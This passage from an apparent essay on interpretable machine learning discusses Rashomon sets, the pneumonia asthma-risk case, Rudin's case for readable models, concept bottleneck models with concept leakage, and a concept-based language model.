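For some explicit classes, people can list every good model. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, with a label at the end of each branch. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to find every good tree on real data sets. The search is difficult because there are so many possible trees, more than 9 × 10²⁰ with ten yes/no features and at most four questions on any branch.

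TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and it keeps every tree whose score is within a chosen proportion of the best. To avoid building the rest, it calculates the lowest score that a half-built tree could still reach. If the best tree has an error rate of 20 per cent and five leaves, and λ is 0.01, its score is 0.25, and a 10 per cent margin puts the cut-off at 0.275. A half-built tree with four leaves, whose finished leaves already misclassify 24 per cent of all cases, would score 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 even if its unfinished branches made no further mistakes. The program can therefore discard it and every tree that extends it. A tighter version of this lower limit also includes errors among cases with identical features but different labels, since no tree can classify all of those correctly.

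On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. BART, a standard sampling method, found 488 distinct trees in that time, and methods that refit trees to many subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not good enough to be in TreeFARMS's set. Xin and colleagues point out that without the full list they would not have known how little the samples covered. Different trees can express the same rule, for instance by applying the same tests in another order, so the 10⁸ trees represent fewer than 10⁸ classifiers.

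The list lets us make statements about all good trees at once. In survey data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, the questions about how often a person goes to bars were the most important in every good tree. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the finding was weaker: features that count prior offences were very important to some good trees. A single tree could not have shown whether these features were important to all good trees or only some.

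Even for decision trees, the full list of good models can be too long to hold in memory. One setting for COMPAS gives 10¹² trees, although TreeFARMS can draw fair samples from its compressed record of them. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, name rule lists and rule sets as other classes whose good models can be listed exactly, but add that methods for rule-based models scale poorly. For black boxes, researchers can only train many models and keep the good ones, which typically finds a small part of the set. That may be enough to show that good networks disagree, but not that they all share some property.

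### Different reasons for the same prediction

Models with similar scores may also rely on different features. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Rashomon in the Streets*, using 2,131 scenes from real driving videos. The models had to predict what the car would do, such as steer left slowly, and identify the object that caused it. They received each scene as a description of how objects were positioned and moved relative to one another.

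The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models, which add together many small trees that correct one another's errors, and 116 graph neural networks, which process a whole scene as a set of related objects. They kept every model that reached at least 95 per cent of the best score for its type, leaving all 100 boosted-tree models and 32 of the networks. They then ranked about 40 input features by importance for each model and scene, using SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a share of the model's output.

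Kendall's W measures agreement between the rankings. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the networks. These values imply an average rank correlation between two models of about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. One network's ranking of the features is therefore almost no help in predicting the ranking of another, equally good network.

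Some of this disagreement is less surprising because models that picked different objects as the cause were explaining different things. When the researchers counted only the models that had picked the right object, agreement (W) rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. But W also rises by chance when fewer rankings are compared (two random rankings average 0.5), so part of the increase may come from the smaller number of models.

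Spieker and colleagues were somewhat reassured by another measure, Fleiss' kappa, which showed agreement of 0.6 to 0.9 on the most influential features. I doubt it deserves much weight.

The paper's description implies a baseline in which models agree about each feature half the time by chance. But most features are outside any model's top five, so models agree about those automatically. With that baseline, models that picked five of 45 features at random would score about 0.6, and models that picked one at random would score about 0.9.

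Spieker and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem and doesn't come only from the modelling. The gap between trees and networks suggests that the type of model also matters a great deal, although the two types received somewhat different inputs. The study covers one data set and one design of each type. It also can't show whether a model's unusual reasons are valid or spurious. For example, a car may stop for a pedestrian or for a ball rolling into the road, but the data record only one cause.

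### A reason for distrust and a chance to choose

The same pattern appears in lending. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict loan default from 23 credit-history features. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, the researchers shuffled that feature's values among the applicants and recorded how much the loss grew. A score of 1.18 means the loss grew by 18 per cent, and 1.00 means shuffling made no difference.

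| Model | Test accuracy | External risk score | Credit inquiries in last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies differ by no more than about two points, roughly their margin of error. Yet the feature that most affects logistic regression's predictions has no effect on the additive model's. Someone who studied only one of these models could easily be misled about what predicts default.

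All four rows can be correct descriptions of their own models. A rejected applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned her down needs an account of that model, and the existence of other good models doesn't make that account false. But the fact that this model relies on credit use doesn't show that credit use is what matters, and the account may not hold after the model is retrained. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) considers the effect a central challenge for anyone who wants to bring the standards of traditional statistical modelling to machine learning.

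Breiman's remedy was to combine many good models into one. In the example of ten classifiers with no shared mistakes, a majority vote would get all 100 cases right. Real copies share most of their mistakes, so a vote helps less. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) add in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that the choice among models may just become a choice among combinations, many of which may fit the data equally well.

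Rudin and colleagues are more optimistic about having many equally accurate models, because the user can choose one that meets other requirements. A lender might require that the predicted risk never falls when the number of missed payments rises, or that error rates be similar for different groups. If the whole set is stored, a program can check each model against a new requirement without retraining. Rudin and colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they see, because they can spot flaws in it. One tool, TimberTrek, lets them browse 1,365 good decision trees for the COMPAS data and pick one that matches what they know. The existence of many equally accurate models is also the basis for the argument that one of them is often readable.

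Both readings are right, I think, but the hopeful one depends on being able to examine the candidates.

 

An engineer with 50 copies of ResNet-50 could choose the one that does best on pixelated images, but should then check it on fresh images, because the best score among 50 is probably partly luck. The stress-test scores were only weakly related, so a good score on pixelated images would be little evidence of how well the network handles blur or a new camera. Someone browsing decision trees can notice a fault that nobody had thought of, such as a branch that lowers the predicted risk for people with more missed payments, whereas an engineer comparing networks can reject one only for faults that someone has already devised a test for.

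## The pneumonia risk models and the rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of pneumonia patients. One model consisted of readable rules, and by reading them the researchers found a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

The group wanted to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Home treatment is far cheaper and, for low-risk patients, probably safer, but sending a high-risk patient home can be fatal. Accuracy is a poor guide to this decision because about 11 per cent of the patients died, so a classifier that predicted survival for everyone would be 89 per cent accurate but useless. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, warned that a model trained for the highest accuracy may not identify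 enough of the patients who need admission.

### How much the networks gained

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others. The records came from 78 hospitals and described each patient by 46 features, such as age, asthma and blood pressure. The methods included a rule learner, a neural network with about 600 weights, and logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

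The researchers used each model to select the patients it rated most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. Among the 30 per cent rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died, whichever model was used. For selections of between 10 and 60 per cent, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of one another, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression. The researchers estimated that confirming the differences would take a study of about 450,000 patients on average.

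This doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which the networks were clearly the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives that account, with two figures for the networks' lead, both measured by the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

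The larger lead, 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, comes from a different, smaller set of patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on up to 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. The models predicted death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care, and 79 of the test patients had at least one of these outcomes. The best model averaged ten networks, each also trained to predict related quantities such as the length and cost of the hospital stay. The table gives the AUC of several models for increasing numbers of training patients. Simple Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

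| Training patients | Multitask networks | Standard networks | Simple Bayes | Rule learner | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.830 | 0.726 | 0.831 | 0.726 | did not converge |
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.854 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression got much worse when the last 401 patients were added. Cooper and colleagues (2005) suspect that its variable-selection procedure was the cause. With 1,200 patients the networks led by about 0.04, and with all 1,601 they did not beat simple Bayes or the rule learner by a statistically significant margin. The well-known gap of 0.09 is therefore between the best network and a regression that had probably gone wrong.

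The smaller lead, about 0.02, is for the 14,199 patients in the 1997 comparison. Caruana and colleagues report it and refer to their accuracy table, but the table has no row for a neural network.

### True in the data, dangerous as advice

The rule learner learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying from one of the two sets of patients. That set was probably the larger one, since the final rules in the 2005 study use 22 variables and asthma is not among them.

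Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the group took the rule to its doctors, who regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals tend to admit them at once, often to intensive care. In their view, this treatment works so well that these patients die less often than others with pneumonia. Neither of Caruana's accounts reports a measurement that confirms this explanation.

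Some invented numbers show why the rule is dangerous. Suppose that 30 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if a doctor sent them home, that intensive care cuts this to 5 per cent, and that 11 per cent of all patients die. The records contain only the 5 per cent death rate for asthmatic patients, because hospitals treated nearly all of them intensively. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a lower risk for asthmatic patients than for patients overall. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that made their risk low.

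A held-out test cannot reveal this fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better than one that does not. The model generalises correctly to new patients who get the usual care, but the doctor wants to know what would happen to patients under different care. Caruana notes that the same prediction would be right for an insurer estimating how many patients will die.

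The problem extends beyond asthma, because all 14,199 patients in the larger set were hospital inpatients and the records include no one treated at home. Cooper and colleagues (2005), whose data did include home patients, explicitly assume that anyone their network would send home would have fared the same there as in hospital. They consider this reasonable because the network would send home only patients with a very low predicted risk. This doesn't protect asthmatic patients, whose predicted risk was low because they were treated in hospital.

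### Why patients got the regression

The researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, and they used logistic regression instead. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or to a positive value.

Caruana and colleagues could have repaired the networks too, and they list several ways to do it, including retraining without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because they had no way to find other faults of the same kind unless someone thought to test for them. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive especially aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

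Nobody had directly observed the asthma rule in the networks either. Caruana and colleagues reason that the more accurate networks must certainly have learned the pattern if the rule learner had, and Caruana later said he was "pretty sure". This is plausible, since the regression had learned it too, but equally accurate models can rely on very different features, as the lending and driving studies found. The group could have settled the question by giving the network the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the outputs, though this test works only for a feature that someone already suspects.

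The rule-based models were also only partly readable. The rule learner in the 1997 study generated 738 rules, and the models built from them used between 90 and 427. Each prediction was a weighted vote among all the rules that applied to the patient. Anyone could read the asthma rule and object to it, but working out how much it affected a given patient meant checking all the others.

The regression was also used outside the project. Fine and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, used the same 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes, and they checked it on 38,039 more. In a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, which Cooper and colleagues (2005) cite, giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

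### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, a type that statisticians devised in the 1980s. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the contributions can be added. The constant β₀ is the baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, at each of its values. The last sum adds a surface for each of a few pairs of features, and each surface can be drawn as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

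A computer can fit the curves with small decision trees. It starts with every curve flat, then fits a tree to the remaining errors using only one feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features and repeats the cycle many times. Since each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single graph of risk against age. When the curves are finished, the program ranks the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features by how well they account for the remaining errors. It kept ten pairs based on tests on held-back training data, which makes 56 terms in all. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and drew the variation around each curve as error bars.

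Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than average. The baseline death rate of 10.9 per cent corresponds to log odds of −2.1. Age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50, zero at about 70, and +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. An 86-year-old who has such a fever and is average on everything else therefore has a score of at least −0.75, or a risk of dying of at least 32 per cent. Anyone can redo this sum and see how much of the risk comes from the fever.

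The researchers also applied the method to a hospital's records of whether patients returned within 30 days of going home. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

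The additive models predicted pneumonia risk slightly better than the tree ensembles, which are too complex for people to read. The regression used age brackets and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up. When the researchers gave the additive model those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its lead over the regression came from the finer shape of its curves.

The readmission model is harder to read. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues do not try to show all of it. Instead, they show three patients, with the six terms that add most to each one's risk. For one patient with a 93 per cent risk, the top four terms were counts of earlier hospital stays and the other two were drugs, an antibiotic and a treatment for high blood pressure and angina. Because the model adds its terms together, they can always be sorted by how much they add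 to a patient's risk. The reasons for a single prediction therefore stay readable even when the full model is too long for anyone to check.

### What the curves revealed

The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too, and it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana adds that it did the same for heart disease. He thinks patients with chest pain or heart disease probably do better for the same reason as those with asthma, because they watch their health, are already under a doctor's care and receive prompt treatment. The group had not noticed these other patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

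The rule learner could have expressed a rule about chest pain, which was one of the 46 features. But it kept a rule only if the rule was reliable enough on the training data and covered at least one patient whom earlier rules had missed, so it could easily leave out a real pattern. A readable model therefore fully explains its own predictions, but it doesn't list every pattern in the data, let alone everything another model has learned. The additive model also can't exactly represent a danger that arises only when three features occur together, because each of its terms uses only one or two features.

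Other details were harder to interpret. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect changes in activity and insurance at retirement. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the fit, since the error bars are wide there. The researchers assume that boosted trees contain similar jumps that nobody sees. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospital database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91 per cent of patients had a zero.

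An expert can edit the model by deleting a curve, which sets its contribution to zero, or by redrawing it. Because each curve averages zero, deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. Repairing the asthma curve will probably make the model do slightly worse on the held-out patients, because those with asthma did survive more often, so anyone who judges the edit by the test score will be inclined to undo it. The expert also cannot determine from the data how high to redraw the asthma curve, because the data include hardly any untreated asthmatic patients.

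Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be a worse repair. Caruana warns that removing such variables from the data does not solve the problem. When a feature is removed, the curves of correlated features can change to take over part of its effect. The pneumonia data has such a feature, the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases it counts. It is safer to keep asthma while fitting the model, so that its effect collects in one visible curve, and then correct that curve.

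### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS rule list

The pneumonia story supports caution about black boxes, but Caruana and colleagues accept at the start of their paper that one must often trade accuracy for readability. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the lending comparison, disputes the need for this trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

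She argues that an explanation of a black box made after training cannot be right everywhere. If it matched the black box on every case, it would be a readable model with the same behaviour, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches on 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the person relying on it doesn't know which those are. She also argues that when a table's columns have clear meanings, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully. A readable model also helps people find errors in the data, and fixing those errors can raise accuracy. She concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well, and that sellers of black boxes should at least have to report how well readable models do.

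Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can use more than 130 items of information. The program CORELS produced a rule list from Florida data that she reports is about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

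A defendant could check this list in a minute and contest it. Someone might well object to predicting an arrest for every 18-year-old man, whatever his record, and can do so only because the rule is visible. The list also has a weakness like that of the asthma rule. It was trained on arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do, so its predictions reflect both even though the rule is readable.

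Finding such a list takes a lot of searching. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes CORELS as the only method that finds the provably best rule list, which it does by discarding partial lists early, much as TreeFARMS does with trees. The paper's own models rank people by urgency. In a falling rule list, the predicted risk drops with each rule, so the first few rules identify the people in most danger. A falling tree allows branches but keeps the same order along each path. The paper reports that falling trees match or beat falling rule lists and other readable models on a new clinical data set and many public ones. The ordering would not have caught the asthma error, because a falling list orders groups by their death rate in the data, which would have put asthmatic patients near the bottom.

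### Why noisy tables leave room for simple rules

Rudin and her collaborators attribute the success of simple models on such tables to noise in the outcomes. Two patients with identical records may differ in whether they survive, and no model can predict that difference from the records. Babbar and colleagues cite proofs by Semenova and others that competitive simple models exist for noisy tables.

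A simplified case shows part of the reason. Suppose that a classifier would have error R if every label were correct, and that chance then flips each label with probability ρ. The classifier is now wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or if it was right before and the label flipped. Its new error is

R(1 − ρ) + (1 − R)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R.

The noise adds ρ to every classifier's error and multiplies the differences between them by 1 − 2ρ. If ρ is 0.3, a perfect classifier has an error of 30 per cent, and one that was 5 points worse has an error of 32 per cent. More models then fall within any fixed margin of the best, so the Rashomon set grows and is more likely to include a simple one. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues add that noise makes complex models less stable from sample to sample, and analysts who notice this in their validation scores tend to move to simpler ones.

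Real noise varies from case to case, and the argument shows that a good simple model is likely but not guaranteed. It also gives no reason to expect one where labels are nearly certain, as they are for most photographs of cats and dogs.

### What a smaller space costs

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining readability. They suppose only that somebody has marked some hypotheses in a space as readable, and ask what happens when the learner must choose from those. For each space, they divide the learned classifier's error into two parts:

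error = (lowest error in the space) + (learned classifier's error − lowest error in the space).

A learned model's error can be split into the approximation error, which is the error of the best hypothesis in the space, and the estimation error, which is the extra error from the learner choosing a worse one. Restricting the learner to a smaller space never lowers the approximation error, because the smaller space contains no hypothesis that the larger one lacks. It may lower the estimation error, because a learner with fewer options is less likely to pick one that fits the training data by luck. Suppose the best network has an error of 10 per cent and the best readable model 12 per cent, but training on a small sample finds a network with 16 per cent and a readable model with 14. Restricting the learner to readable models then lowers the error by two points. With much more data, training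 might find a network close to 10 per cent and a readable model close to 12, and the restriction would raise the error by about two points.

The 2005 pneumonia study shows a similar pattern. Simple Bayes is an additive model because its log odds are a sum of one contribution per feature. When trained on 100 patients, it had an AUC of 0.831, compared with 0.726 for the standard networks. With 1,601 patients, the two were level, and the multitask networks did slightly better than both.

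The theory measures the size of a space by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For Aldo's 96 days, the space of all labellings has a VC dimension of 96. The 973 conjunctions have a VC dimension of at most 9, because labelling ten days in every way would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hypotheses. The worst-case gap between training error and true error is proportional to √(VC dimension / number of examples), so the unrestricted learner needs roughly ten times as many examples for the same guarantee.

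This probably overstates what a neural network would gain from the restriction. As Dziugaite and colleagues point out, a particular classifier can generalise much better than the worst case, and networks already favour some of the functions they can express. The restriction can also do more harm than lowering the accuracy of the best hypothesis. If the larger space contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to C/m, where C is the capacity and m the number of examples. In a space without one, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(C/m). When C/m is 0.01, those quantities are 0.01 and 0.1.

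Requiring a readable rule can also make learning slower. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules made of three conjunctions joined by "or", such as "sunny and warm, or windy and dry, or cloudy and mild". A person can read such a rule easily, but if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast program can always learn a good one. The problem becomes easy if the program may write its answer in another form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each saying that at least one of three simple facts is true. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40³ = 64,000 possible conditions. The learner starts with all of them and strikes out each one that a positive example violates, much as Find-S does for Aldo. This is fast, but the answer may have thousands of conditions, and the number of examples the learner needs grows with the cube of the number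 of features instead of in proportion to it.

### A test on 55 tables

In theory, a readable model can be less accurate than a black box, equally accurate or more accurate, so experiments have to settle the question for ordinary tables. Gerber and Lloyd (2026), in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, compared nine models on 55 data sets from engineering, science, economics and the social sciences. One was the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model fitted by boosting, much as in the pneumonia work. It was statistically tied with random forests and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. TabPFN, a pretrained network, ranked first on most of the data sets.

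The result favours Rudin, with some reservations. The models predicted quantities, such as prices, rather than classes. The test behind the word "tied" compares the models' average ranks. By its standard formula, with nine models and 55 data sets, two models' average ranks must differ by about 1.6 places for the difference to be statistically significant. A small but steady disadvantage could therefore go undetected, and ranks don't show how much accuracy a user would give up. In Gerber and Lloyd's full-scale check of eight of the data sets, XGBoost had the highest average accuracy.

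Gerber and Lloyd found six competitive models statistically indistinguishable. That group includes the additive model but not the two simplest models in the comparison, a linear model and a single decision tree. Their evidence that readable models can be competitive on tabular data therefore applies to models with a separate curve for every feature, which take much longer to check than the few lines of the COMPAS list.

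## Networks that must predict through named concepts

The additive models in those comparisons are readable because each curve belongs to a feature the reader already understands, such as age or temperature. The same method applied to a photograph would produce a curve for each pixel's brightness, which would teach a reader little. Some designers therefore train a network to turn its input into named concepts and predict the label from those. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each concept, and all the information used for the prediction must pass through that layer.

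### From pixels to concepts to a label

Early systems of this kind, which recognised faces and animals, fell out of favour because ordinary networks were more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird has a black wing.

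They took a standard image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept. A smaller second stage computes the label from those units. For the birds, this stage scores each species by a weighted sum of the 112 concepts, so a reader can check whether a black wing counts in favour of a crow. For the knees, it is a three-layer network, which is harder to read, but a person can still change one concept and see how the grade changes.

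The training examples need labels for their concepts as well as their classes, and training reduces two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the label loss does the same for the final prediction. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts and meets the first stage's predictions only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the first stage learns first, and the second stage then learns from its imperfect predictions. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

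label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

The designer chooses λ. A small value lets the concept units drift away from their names if this improves the final prediction.

| Model | Error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out after training) |

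The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of them to match the ordinary network. On bird species, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' error rates were more than six points higher.

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, and for the test they shuffled the pairing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. The bottleneck models did better because a concept such as a black wing occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poorer guide to the concept than to the species.

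### Correcting a concept

A person can also correct a bottleneck model while using it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the second stage will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten cut the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were replaced, as one would expect, because its second stage had learned from true concepts.

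Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones can also raise the error, as it did slightly when Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1. The second stage had learned to use the first stage's own version of each concept, which no longer matched the concept's name. Corrections also helped less when the second stage was a plain weighted sum, the form that is easiest to interpret, and the researchers could not explain why.

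Correcting concepts also improved the bird models, but those results are optimistic because they assume that the person making the corrections never misjudges an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Leakage occurs when concept values carry information that their names do not express. Suppose two species both have red wings, and a jointly trained network gives "red wing" a score of 0.7 for one and 0.9 for the other. A reader takes both scores to mean "yes", but the second stage can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.8. If a person then "corrects" the score to 1 for a bird of the first species, the prediction switches to the wrong species.

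Rounding every score to yes or no would stop this trick, but the bird data allow another. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged. All photographs of a species therefore have the same 112 labels, and each species has its own combination. A network that recognises the species by any means can get every label right by reproducing that combination, including the colour of legs that the photograph doesn't show.

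In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues measured how much the concepts in CUB, the bird data set, reveal about the species. They gave classifiers the original concept labels for each photograph but not the photograph itself. The best one identified species with 37.5 per cent accuracy, while a joint bottleneck model trained on the majority labels reached 72.6 per cent. The concepts could support higher accuracy than 37.5 per cent, because one online worker labelled each photograph and sometimes made mistakes, and a yes-or-no label discards detail that a network can use. Still, the 35-point gap is too large to credit to the named concepts without further evidence.

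### Where the evidence for a concept comes from

The same researchers trained networks on the concepts alone, then tested how well a simple classifier could name the species from the concept scores. With scores from ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, the classifier was 72 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent when each score could depend only on a patch 33 pixels square, and to 32 and 16 per cent with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. Some of this loss occurred because small patches also make real concepts harder to recognise. Concept accuracy fell from 95.8 to 90.4 per cent with the 33-pixel patches. But most of the information about species in the ResNet-50 scores came from outside any single patch.

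Patches also show which part of the bird produced a score. With the majority labels, the patch that decided a head concept lay near the head 80 per cent of the time, but the patch for a body concept lay near the body only 18 per cent of the time. Scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly came from the head, which is a good guide to the species and therefore to every concept on the species' list. With labels for individual photographs, the figure for the body rose to 46 per cent, but the figure for the tail reached only 8 per cent. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* gave examples of the problem in 2021, with heat maps in which the evidence for wing pattern or leg colour covered the whole bird. That study used the same λ values as Koh and colleagues and acknowledged that its results depended heavily on that choice.

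A reader of such a model can see exactly how much "grey breast" adds to a species' score. But an ordinary image network still predicts "grey breast" from the pixels, and in these tests it often relied on the bird's face.

### A channel for what the names miss

No list of concepts covers everything that helps to predict a label, and leakage is one way a network compensates for the missing information. Koh and colleagues suggested supplying that information more openly, through a side channel that passes the input directly to the second stage. But the channel may also carry information about bone spurs, so changing the value for bone spurs may not remove their effect.

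A later design, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a list of internal numbers as well as a visible score. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model identified the bird species correctly in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 69.7 per cent for a classifier that saw only the visible scores. When they blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to, the visible score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted species still changed in 19.4 per cent of cases, usually for no reason that a person could see in the scores.

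### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models predict the next token from the text so far. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, instead fills in blanks, working through a text in blocks of 64 tokens. For each blank it scores 100,281 possible tokens, computing each score from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.

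Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used other models to label more than a trillion tokens of training text, which was too much for people to label by hand. One model attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. A program grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the remaining groups. This left 33,732 concepts, of which 38 per cent fall under science and 8 per cent under medicine. About 80 describe tone rather than subject. A smaller model then marked which concepts occur in each passage of the training text.

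To test whether the concepts mean anything to people, the developers showed volunteers only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. The volunteers judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of responses and were incoherent in 17 per cent. Blind raters then compared possible names for 34 of the concepts, giving the machine's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. The naming seems sound, although some groups of words may not share a clear idea.

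### How a token's score adds up

An ordinary language model ends by computing a long list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. To score a token, it multiplies each number in h by a weight belonging to that token and adds up the results. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts, so the score of token y becomes

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1. Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the concept, W_y is the token's list of weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The second sum does the same for unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. ε is the part of h that the two sums leave out.

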